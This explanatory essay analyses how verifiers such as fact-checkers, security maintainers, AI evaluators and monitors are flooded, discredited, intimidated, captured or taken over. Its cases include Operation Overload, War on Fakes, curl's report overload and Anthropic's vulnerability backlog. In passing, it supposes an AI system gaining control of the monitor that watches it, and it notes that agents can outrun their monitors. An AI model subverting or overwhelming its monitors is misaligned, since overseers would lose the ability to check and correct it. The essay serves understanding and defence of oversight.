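# Attacks on verifiers: how fact-checkers, auditors and AI evaluators are overloaded, discredited and captured

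## The difference between fooling a check and attacking the checker

A forger tries to fool a check with a document good enough to pass inspection. An attack on the checker is a campaign to exhaust, smear, frighten or buy the inspector. It can work even with a clumsy fake, which gets through if the inspector has no time to look at it or if nobody believes what the inspector reports.

A verifier is a person, organisation or tool whose judgement others rely on to decide whether something is true, safe or compliant. Examples include fact-checkers, financial and environmental auditors, peer reviewers of scientific journals, and the scanners that software companies use to find security holes in their code. The development of artificial intelligence has added evaluators, which are organisations or teams that test AI models for capabilities, risks or safety practices, and monitors, which are people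 or AI systems that watch an AI system's behaviour while it is in use. An attack on a verifier reduces its capacity, honesty, willingness or credibility instead of disguising the thing the verifier examines.

People can fool automated fact-checkers by manipulating the claims and evidence they read. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods. The five mechanisms below instead target the checker itself, or its standing with the people who rely on it.

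### Five mechanisms

Flooding means sending a verifier more material than it can examine, with or without intent to harm. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a deliberate case, a pro-Russian campaign of the same name whose operators pressed newsrooms to verify fakes made to waste their time. In security, an intruder can set off hundreds of false alarms so that the analyst on duty misses the real one. AI can cause flooding without any ill will, when a company runs more AI agents than its monitors can follow and a growing share of the logs goes unread.

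Discrediting a verifier means persuading its audience to disbelieve it whatever it finds. The day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a website called War on Fakes opened with the look and vocabulary of a Western fact-checking outlet. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth*, an account of Russian tactics against fact-checkers, describes it as a propaganda channel meant to undermine trust in the genuine ones. A software vendor does something similar on a small scale when it answers a bug report by calling the researcher a publicity-seeker. AI evaluators have begun to face the same tactic, or something close to it. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, places METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, in "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts".

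Intimidation makes verifiers check less by putting them at personal, legal or financial risk. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, exposed the main suspects in the 2018 Skripal poisoning, and in 2021 Russia designated it a "foreign agent". Russia's security service has since accused one of the group's journalists of helping to plot the hijacking of a Russian jet, based on an AI-generated video, according to Cardiff University. A milder form of intimidation is the lawyer's letter that security researchers may receive after reporting a flaw.

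The nearest case in AI is in dispute. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They had helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three wrote that their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Both claims could be true, since a justified dismissal can still frighten the people who remain.

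Capture is a less visible attack, in which a verifier comes to favour the party it checks because it depends on that party for money, access or appointment. Fact-checking organisations received an average of 34.3% of their 2025 revenue from the programme through which Meta pays them to check posts on its platforms, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). This is evidence of dependence, but not of biased verdicts. The same risk arises when a company chooses and pays the firm that certifies its security.

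Officials at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that assesses new AI systems, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that someone will alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

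In a takeover, the bluntest of the five attacks, an adversary gains control of a verifier's tool, account or role. For example, a hijacker could publish verdicts from a fact-checker's account, or an AI system could gain control of the monitor watching it. This has already happened in computer security, where attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that programmers use to find vulnerabilities. War on Fakes was not a takeover, because its makers built a counterfeit fact-checker and never controlled a genuine one.

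### What each attack takes away

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the mechanisms apart. It is a homemade device with no standing in the literature:

value of checking = share of cases examined × accuracy × share of the audience that believes the result

A fact-checking desk might check half of the claims in circulation, judge 90% of those correctly, and be trusted by 60% of readers. The value of its checking is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. Loosely speaking, if every reader sees every claim, 27 of every 100 encounters end with the reader accepting a correct verdict from the desk.

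Halving any one factor halves the product, from 0.27 to 0.135. The calculation becomes 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 if the desk examines only a quarter of the claims, 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.6 if its accuracy falls to 0.45, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 if only three readers in ten still believe it. An adversary who wants to destroy half the value of the desk's work can therefore attack whichever factor is easiest to lower. Flooding and intimidation lower the share of cases examined, capture and takeover lower accuracy, and discrediting lowers belief.

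Because the factors are multiplied, better work also does little to offset discrediting unless readers notice it. Suppose a smear campaign halves the number of people who believe the desk, cutting the total from 0.27 to 0.135. If the editors then eliminate every error, accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1.0, but the total rises only to 0.15, so almost all of the loss remains.

Real values for these factors are hard to find. Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) provides a rough proxy for belief. It reports that in the European Union in the second half of 2024, an average of 47% of people on Facebook who started to share fact-checked content gave up after a warning appeared. Some of them might have given up anyway, and people can decline to share a post without believing the label on it.

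For AI evaluation, the first factor may well be the weak one. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final version, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it, however accurate and trusted the testing was. Apollo is an evaluator working to get its staff embedded inside AI companies, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about timing holds regardless.

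### Where the accounting breaks down

The three factors affect one another. A flooded checker hurries and makes more mistakes, so accuracy falls along with coverage. A discredited checker may lose funders, then staff, and so examine less. Fact-checking in 2025 shows how hard the causes are to separate. The share of organisations facing lawsuits rose from 16.4% to 20.4% in a year, and 45.3% reported falling revenue. Coverage shrank in every topic category, and the share of organisations checking claims about climate science dropped from 75.2% to 55.5%. The International Fact-Checking Network, which collected these figures, could not tell whether teams were doing less because they were short of money or because they had chosen to narrow their scope. Yet 62% of the same organisations reported a growing audience, so the factors do not always fall together.

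Trust in a fact-checker is also harder to measure than a single fraction suggests. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Martel and Rand that warning labels reduce belief in false claims, and the sharing of them, even among people who highly distrust fact-checkers. Someone who tells a pollster that fact-checkers are liars may still hesitate over a labelled post. If so, a successful smear reduces a fact-checker's influence by less than the drop in stated trust implies.

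A bigger flaw is that the product can never fall below zero. It counts a wrong verdict as worthless, but a wrong verdict that people believe does harm. Subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones accounts for this. The healthy desk then scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.24. With accuracy at 0.45, it scores 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.55) × 0.6 = −0.03, which means it misinforms slightly more than it informs. Capture and takeover are especially dangerous for this reason. Flooding at worst leaves people without a check, but an adversary who controls the verdicts also gains all the trust the verifier has earned.

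The formula leaves out deterrence. Suppose the prospect of inspection keeps 80 of 100 factories within their pollution limits. The formula counts the cases the inspector judges correctly but not the dumping that never happened. Deterrence depends on what the factories expect and hardly at all on the public's opinion of the inspector. So the loss can be much larger than the three factors indicate when an inspector is visibly frightened off. It can be smaller when someone secretly bribes the inspector, until the other factories find out.

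### Why the verifier can be the cheaper target

Suppose that disguising one false claim well enough to fool a checker takes an adversary one unit of effort, and that putting the checker out of action takes a hundred. An adversary with more than a hundred claims to place would then do better to attack the checker. One checker handles many claims, so disabling it helps every later false claim, including those nobody has thought of yet. Such an attack therefore makes more sense for adversaries who expect to have things to hide for a long time, such as a government at war or an industry under permanent regulation. It also helps every other liar whose claims the checker would have examined, with no effort on their part.

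Attacking a fact-checker can affect many posts at once. In the second half of 2024, by Meta's count, Facebook used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million pieces of content in the EU, or about 180 per article. An adversary who stops one article from appearing therefore keeps warnings off about 180 posts on average, and one who forces a fact-checking organisation to close stops all its future articles.

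Sometimes many verifiers depend on the same source of support, and whoever controls it can affect them all at once. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found nearly 160 fact-checking projects in Meta's programme early that year, about a third of the active projects in the world. One budget decision by Meta could affect these projects more than a campaign against each of them separately.

Attacking the checker stops being the better option when there are plenty of substitutes. If ten independent organisations can check the same claim and the public will listen to any of them, the adversary has to disable all ten, which takes a thousand units instead of a hundred. But the substitutes must be independent. Ten checkers with the same funder can be disabled together. Ten that rely on the same software or training may also have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the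 same cases, so adding verifiers helps less than their number suggests. AI evaluation looks vulnerable because one objection can hurt the standing of several groups at once. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a robust set of testing groups, but also White House officials and AI executives who see some of them as too close to the leading AI companies.

Attacking a verifier also risks exposure, because an attack tends to leave witnesses, and an inspector who goes public with a threat alerts everyone that there may be something to find. According to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers in Southeast Europe say the operation lost most of its effect on them once they recognised the pattern and warned one another. Capture is much harder to expose, because the captured verifier keeps issuing verdicts on time and they look the same as before. Exposing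 it may take a backcheck, in which another party makes an unannounced second measurement to test whether the first verifier reported truthfully.

### Damage without an enemy, and criticism without an attack

None of this damage requires intent. Social media carries more material than fact-checkers can examine, regardless of who posted it or why. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, cut media funding in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. If a fact-checking desk closes as a result, the share of claims examined falls as much as if a hostile government had closed it. Intent still matters a good deal for assigning blame and for predicting what comes next, since an enemy adapts to defences, unlike a budget cut.

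Criticizing a verifier is not in itself an attack. Verifiers make mistakes, and some deserve to lose their audience. A fact-checking desk that misinformed more than it informed would do less harm if fewer people believed it. Fact-checkers' own rules provide for outside criticism. The International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to disclose their funding and correction policies, and to document each check so that others can repeat it.

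The complaints about METR show how fair criticism and discrediting can mix. Curi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is married to one of the people who led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. METR, which took part in that investigation, has said that it takes no money from the companies building the most advanced models, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It is reasonable to ask about a conflict of interest here, and readers can check the answer and decide whether it is good enough. Foundation for Freedom Online also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which seems to have no bearing on whether METR tested a model properly. That objection would apply equally to every result METR has ever published, right or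 wrong, which is why it starts to discredit the organisation rather than criticise its work.

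## Overloading checkers with more than they can examine

A checker gets into trouble some way before the incoming material exceeds what it can examine. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Suppose that reports reach a small security team at an average rate of λ a week and that the team can examine μ a week. In the simplest model, reports arrive at random moments, some take much longer than others, and the team works through them in order. The mean time between a report's arrival and the team's verdict is then

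mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a team can examine 10 reports a week and 8 arrive each week, the average report gets its verdict after half a week. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks. The wait grows even though the team still has a little time to spare on average, because it cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. At 10 or more a week, there is no stable average wait because the backlog has no limit. With 12 arriving, the backlog grows by about two reports a week, or roughly a hundred in a year.

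An adversary can therefore cause long delays with only a few fake reports. Adding 1.5 worthless reports a week to 8 genuine ones quadruples the wait for everybody, to two weeks. Making the fakes harder to dismiss works just as well as sending more of them. If reports take longer to check and the team's capacity falls from 10 a week to 8.5, the wait is again two weeks with only 8 arrivals a week. The steep curve also helps defenders, because at 9.5 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 10 to 12 cuts the wait from two weeks to less than three days.

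Real teams don't follow the model exactly. They look at the most alarming reports first, work late, or skim, so overload may lead to tired staff and hasty verdicts with little visible delay. The same worry applies to people who have to approve the actions of AI agents.

Checkers are easy to flood because writing a report usually takes far less work than examining one. Suppose a chatbot lets someone produce a plausible report in five minutes, and a specialist needs two hours to show that it is wrong. One hour of writing then creates 24 hours of examination, or three working days. Email makes the ratio worse, since a sender can put the same false claim to 250 newsrooms with about as much effort as sending it to one, and each newsroom has to decide separately how to respond.

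### Operation Overload

The people behind Operation Overload exploited that ratio on purpose. CheckFirst, the Finnish company that named the campaign, traced it to August 2023 and worked out how its operators released each false story. They first fabricated videos with the logos of real broadcasters, photographs of graffiti that didn't exist, and screenshots of fake newspaper articles. They posted these on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. Next, accounts on X spread the fakes and asked newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify them. Finally, the operators sent the emails, which linked to the earlier posts. By then, a journalist who looked into the story would find it in several places and formats, which made it seem to be spreading by itself.

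The senders posed as concerned citizens and used subject lines such as "Please check". They wrote from Gmail accounts, Monday to Friday, and paused on the main Western bank holidays, perhaps because they wanted staff to be at work when the emails arrived.

By June 2024 CheckFirst had counted more than 800 organisations that the operators had approached in nearly 2,400 tweets. It had also found more than 250 fact-checks and other articles about the fakes, and collected over 200 emails from the roughly 20 organisations that had shared their mail. A larger dataset, which CheckFirst obtained later that year, showed around 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations between January and September 2024, or about seven a week for each organisation. Spending half an hour on each email would take 35,500 hours, about a year's work for 20 people. The time actually spent depends on how many of the emails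 anyone opened.

The operators then took up consumer AI tools. Gilbert reports in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* that they put out 587 different fakes in the eight months to May 2025, against 230 in the year to June 2024, which is nearly four times the monthly rate. In one video they cloned the voice of a French university lecturer over footage of her talking about a prize, so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot. CheckFirst counted more than 180 people and institutions whose identities the operators used in this period. Gilbert reports that they have sent up to 170,000 emails since September 2024. The researchers found no sign that the operators had used AI to write the emails.

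The operators wanted to exhaust fact-checkers, but they also wanted them to publish. In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the claims. According to CheckFirst, the sender expressed respect in response and asked whether the work could be "seen by as many people as possible". Investigating the claims took up fact-checkers' working hours, and publishing a debunk also helped spread them. A debunk carries the falsehood to readers who might never have seen it, under the name of an outlet they trust.

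CheckFirst took a sample of about 50 fakes and found 250 articles about them, an average of five each. Some stories attracted dozens. Much of this work was duplication, and CheckFirst treats the coverage as proof that the campaign achieved its goals. The coverage does show that the operators got attention, but it is weaker evidence of harm, because counting the debunks doesn't show which other claims the fact-checkers would have examined in that time, or whether the debunks led anyone to believe the fakes.

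There is also reason to doubt that the fakes spread far on their own. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, followed about 300 of the campaign's accounts in the second quarter of 2025. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (ISD, 2025) reports that X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and that ISD saw little real engagement with the rest. Gilbert reports 3 million views for 13 TikTok accounts, but ISD found some TikTok accounts with more likes than views, which is usually a sign of bots, so the campaign's view counts are somewhat suspect.

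Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe kept receiving the emails even after they had learned to recognise and ignore them. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian fact-checking outlet Faktograf told SEE Check that the first few looked like legitimate inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. Vesna Radojević of Serbia's Raskrikavanje noticed that the emails were always in English and used the same strong words, such as "scandal" and "shock". In the queue model, the arrival rate λ stayed high but the service rate μ rose, because fact-checkers can dismiss a familiar fake in seconds.

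This evidence comes from a few fact-checkers describing their own work, and the damage to their newsrooms may never have been severe. Darvin Murić of Montenegro's Raskrinkavanje resented every wasted minute, but the emails had not disrupted the newsroom's work overall. Ilić worried more about newsrooms that did not know they were dealing with a campaign. Radojević warned that after months of harmless emails, someone might click on one that carried spyware.

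Public exposure has not ended the operation. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) counts 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, more than two a day. The videos made false accusations against 53 politicians, including accusations of murder and corruption. CeMAS, the German research centre that produced the count, says the campaign's methods include mass emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers, and presumes that tying up their capacity is still one of the campaign's aims.

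### From worthless reports to good ones

The inbox of curl's maintainers filled up without any hostile campaign against them. curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. In April 2019 the project began offering cash rewards for reports of real security flaws, through a bug bounty platform called HackerOne. curl's founder, Stenberg, gives the figures in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog. By about the start of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 revealed security flaws and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds were neither, but the maintainers could usually spot the rubbish quickly.

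Chatbots made worthless bug reports look more credible. On 28 December 2023 someone reported a dangerous memory error in curl, writing in proper English and proposing a fix. Nineteen minutes later Daniel Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the error. He asked the reporter where it was, received a series of invented answers, and closed the case that afternoon. Stenberg wrote that the more convincing a worthless report looked, the more time and energy it took to dismiss.

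The problem got worse in 2025, when the share of reports that turned out to be real flaws fell below 5%, from above 15% in earlier years. In May of that year, in a post preserved by Willison (2025), Stenberg compared the flood to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone knocks a website offline with junk traffic. The project began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and it banned anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

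The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Stenberg suspected the money was a big part of the attraction. It can't be the whole explanation, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about the same number of reports or slightly fewer over the same year.

Even then, Stenberg did not reject AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a conference talk he gave around this time about both poor AI reports and AI tools that found flaws other tools had missed. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg estimates that the project's own use of such tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months.

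Stenberg says the reports became good around March 2026, and by April he had announced that the slop was gone (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The volume had doubled again, and the share of reports that identified real flaws was back to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend. In an interview with a Swedish electronics magazine, Stenberg attributed it mainly to better tools (etn.se, *New problem*). By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

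This was a new kind of overload for the maintainers. If 2025 had brought 100 reports, fewer than 5 of them real, then doubling the volume at a 15% success rate would mean 200 reports with 30 real flaws, at least six times as many. The number of reports that reveal no security flaw would also rise, from a little over 95 to 170. Many of those are still of some use. In one April week, the project received seven reports and confirmed one. In *Daniel's week April 11, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) remarked that the others tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

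A true report also makes more work than a false one. Maintainers are finished with a false report once they reject it, but if the flaw is real, they have to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when it entered the code, publish an advisory and keep in touch with the finder. In May, halfway through a release cycle, curl already had 12 confirmed flaws waiting for publication, a record for the project. Stenberg, who normally works 50-hour weeks, was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about it for the first time.

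Stenberg could in principle have ignored the reports, but some of them matter a great deal. In October, curl moved up a release to fix 22 flaws (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). One was of high severity, a rating curl had given to only two published flaws since 2021.

### Two queues for AI-found flaws

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has run into the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Suspected flaws from that scan normally pass through two queues, first for human reviewers to check whether they are real and then for the software's maintainers to repair them.

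The first queue holds far more than its reviewers can examine. By early October the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000, and Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human validation as the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) puts the total on 2 November at 37,966, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. They had reviewed 1,368 of these since 26 August, or about 140 a week, while the model added nearly 12,000 candidates in roughly the same period. At 140 a week, the reviewers would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if the model found nothing else.

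The second queue, at the maintainers' end, is harder to measure. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, about 4% had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September.

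Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own dashboard and concluded that part of it is sound but part misreads the figures. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, for instance, makes maintainers look responsible for a backlog that is mostly still waiting for review. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

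The count of fixes also seems to lag behind the repairs. At the end of November, Anthropic reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The count had risen by 412 in four weeks, after rising by 15 in two months. Maintainers may have worked faster that month, but the jump looks at least partly like records catching up. Even so, only 12% of the flaws had a confirmed patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

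Delay matters more when there is a deadline. People who find a flaw usually give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day period for the more serious flaws in January 2027. In the simple queue, the share of reports that take longer than t weeks is e^(−(μ−λ)t). If the team that can handle 10 reports a week and receives 9.5 had a 90-day deadline, about 0.2% of flaws would become public before the team had dealt with them. With a 30-day deadline, about 12% would. There is still a case for the shorter period, because criminals can use similar AI tools to find the flaw in the meantime.

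It is also unclear how much of the checking a better bug-finding tool can take over from maintainers. Anthropic's reviewers confirm 94.2% of the candidates they examine. Yet according to VulnCheck, curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. The two rates cover different sets of reports, and the people judging them may have different standards. An earlier Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts that the curl team accepted one after several hours of work. Three of the others concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Someone who knew the software well had to make those distinctions, and such people are scarce.

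### What defences cost honest reporters

Removing the reward is the simplest defence, and at curl it seemed to work for a few weeks. Stenberg wrote shortly before 1 March that the inflow of reports had fallen substantially. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the drop may have had more than one cause. Skilled researchers lost bounties that had averaged more than $1,100 per confirmed flaw. They, or others like them, evidently kept looking, because the good reports of spring 2026 came without any bounty. Finding a flaw in curl helps a researcher's reputation because the project is famous, but an obscure project that stopped paying might receive no reports at all.

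A deposit would leave the reward in place but charge people for rejected reports, which on paper deters mass submissions without deterring experts. Suppose the bounty is $500 and a reporter spends $5 worth of effort on a machine-written report with a 5% chance of success. The expected profit is $20, so the reporter gains by sending as many as possible. If the reporter also forfeits a $25 deposit whenever the project rejects a report, the expected profit becomes a loss of $3.75. An expert who puts in $100 worth of work for a 50% chance of success still expects to gain $137.50.

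Stenberg decided against requiring a deposit. Collecting small payments from many countries and handling refunds and complaints is a burden, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A deposit also makes little sense once the bounty has gone, because even an expert could then only lose money by reporting a flaw. A newsroom can hardly charge its readers for sending in tips.

Reputation thresholds have a similar weakness, because they shut out honest newcomers along with spammers. A project can refuse reports from new accounts or limit how many each account may send, and curl wanted a platform that allowed such rules. A good record also doesn't guarantee a good report. The person who sent the false alarm of December 2023 had a decent reputation on HackerOne. In 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but the question is now much less useful because nearly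 every report shows signs of AI, including the good ones.

Automated triage saves the most time when a machine can test the submission directly. Maintainers of curl can wait to review a proposed code change until it has passed some 200 automated checks. A claim that the code contains a flaw is harder to test automatically. A project could require a working demonstration that a computer can run, but it would then lose reports from people who can spot a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

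Filters that judge reports by their text will make mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm as the reports improve. Suppose a filter removes 90% of worthless reports but also 10% of real ones. With 100 reports, 5 of them real, it leaves about 14 to read and discards an average of one real report in every two such batches. Exhausted maintainers may find that worthwhile. With 200 reports, 30 of them real, the same filter leaves 44 and discards three real ones. A project that designed its filter for the slop of 2025 would have been discarding valuable reports by the following spring.

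In July 2026 curl took a blunter measure and stopped handling vulnerability reports until 3 August, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Within days the maintainers felt relief and went back to work they had neglected. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers expected many reports on reopening, since about 30 should have built up over the month at the earlier pace. *Daniel's week August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records only seven in the first week, one of them real. Perhaps other people's reports had only been duplicates, or the finders had lost interest, or some of them had kept what they found.

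It is unknown whether that month-long pause did any harm. Anyone who discovered a serious flaw on 2 July had no official way to tell the project until the pause ended, while an attacker who found the same flaw could use it at once. Stenberg thought harm unlikely but admitted that it was too early to know. A short, announced break suits volunteers worn out by reports from well-meaning strangers. It would be a poor response to people who flood the inbox on purpose, because they would want it closed.

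Opt-in scanning gives maintainers some control over their workload without refusing reports altogether. Projects that join the service Anthropic launched in October receive regular free scans from its strongest models, so their maintainers have at least asked for the extra work. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the job of validation to maintainers. If so, it reduces Anthropic's backlog by adding to theirs.

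For fact-checkers, the most promising defence is to answer a campaign as a whole. CheckFirst advises journalists who cover one of Operation Overload's fakes to flag the broader campaign behind it. ISD would go further and report on the operation only if it gains notable real engagement or changes tactics, or if large datasets reveal patterns that help people detect its content. If fact-checkers had shared the work on the 50 fakes in CheckFirst's sample, they could have published 50 articles instead of 250, or a single warning about all of them. Publishing fewer articles saves time and denies the operators the publicity they want.

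This approach works only as long as the fakes resemble one another, and it has drawbacks. A fake that does spread widely may circulate longer before anyone responds to it. And a worried reader who writes from a Gmail account, in clumsy English, with a link to something on Telegram, looks just like one of the operators and may never get a reply.

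## Persuading audiences to distrust the checkers

Flooding fact-checkers with claims leaves some claims unchecked, but a successful smear undermines even the checks they complete, because readers who have come to distrust a fact-checker also distrust whatever it publishes next.

Elementary probability gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a claim by a politician she supports is false. She believes that a certain fact-checker puts a "false" label on 90% of false claims and, by mistake, on 10% of true ones. If this claim gets the label, she should be 90% sure that it is false. Then someone persuades her that there is a 50% chance that the fact-checker is a partisan who calls everything from her side false. She should now expect the label on 95% of false claims (the average of 90 and 100) and on 55% of true ones (the average of 10 and 100), so it should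 convince her much less:

probability that the claim is false = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

If she becomes certain of the bias, she learns nothing from the label and stays at 50%. The smear doesn't have to mention the claim, so it works equally well against verdicts the fact-checker hasn't written yet. But it doesn't weaken a verdict that a claim from her side is true. A partisan of this sort would never give that verdict, so when the fact-checker does, she has as much reason to believe it as before.

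### Accusations, real errors and imitations

An accusation of bias or hidden funding is easy to make, because the accuser doesn't have to read the work. It can apparently do as much damage as pointing out a real flaw, which takes some skill to find. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 other adults unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a criticism. When people read that the scientist had a financial conflict of interest, their support for the claim fell by 0.59 points among the students and 0.83 among the other adults, on a six-point scale. When they read about a flaw in the research itself, it fell by 0.63 and 0.57. They hardly reacted when they read that the scientist was sloppy or had a degree from a poor university.

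People trying to counter falsehoods also discredit the sources that spread them. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested this tactic on 292 readers of invented news reports. Exposing a source's conflict of interest made readers rely less on the false claim. A plain correction worked better, and the two together worked best.

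Every verifier makes mistakes, so an attacker can also wait for a real one and keep publicizing it. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 people, most of whom read that a public health agency, an alternative news outlet or a neutral source had made a serious error. On a seven-point scale, trust in the agency was 0.39, 0.34 and 1.32 points lower among people who read about its error than among those who read about no error. Trust in its rivals did not rise. In two of the experiments, trust also fell in some sources that had made no mistake. This pattern would help an attacker who only wants people to give up on finding out what is true, but not one who hopes to win the audience over.

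The other ways to discredit checkers involve imitating them. An attacker can impersonate a particular organisation, much as Operation Overload put real broadcasters' logos on its fabricated videos, or set up a rival that publishes in the format of a fact-check. War on Fakes, one such rival, claimed to be apolitical. By early May 2022 it had more than 700,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram, where it ran at least eight channels, several of them for particular regions, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022).

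The organisation behind it is ANO Dialog, a Russian nonprofit that Moscow's Department of Information and Technology founded in 2019, according to *Putin's new plan to undermine fact checking* by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that studies disinformation. The European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023, partly for operating War on Fakes, and the US Treasury did so in 2024, as the German broadcaster DW reports in *Fact check* (2025).

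ANO Dialog and the state news agency TASS then founded the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which they announced at a Moscow forum in November 2024 and Russia's foreign ministry unveiled the following April. According to the Russian announcement *GFCN Announces the Launch of Free Educational Projects for Fact-Checkers Worldwide*, the network's president is Vladimir Tabak, who also heads ANO Dialog. In it, Tabak puts the membership at more than 55 experts from 37 countries. The network's acronym differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers. The GFCN thus copies a certifying body, whereas War on Fakes had copied a fact-checking outlet.

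A reader who sees two "fact-checks" with opposite verdicts may conclude that a fact-check is just another opinion. Tommaso Canetta of EDMO told DW that initiatives like the GFCN "pollute the term and muddy the waters". This effect is plausible, but subscriber numbers can't confirm it because they only measure reach. Experiments by Dawson and colleagues only partly support it. When the alternative outlet made the error, trust in the public agency fell from 5.22 to 4.66 in one experiment but barely changed in the other two.

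### What experiments have measured

There is little direct evidence of how attacks on fact-checkers affect audiences. It is hard to find an experiment in which researchers exposed people to a smear against a fact-checking organisation and then tested whether they believed its next verdict.

The closest test dates from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed 4,186 people, in two samples, different versions of a news article. A control group read about birdwatching. Others read about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had described crime in America as rising. Some versions added a fact-check citing FBI figures that showed a long-term fall in crime. Two of those also included a response from Paul Manafort, the campaign's chairman, who rejected the figures in both and in one added that nobody should trust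 the FBI.

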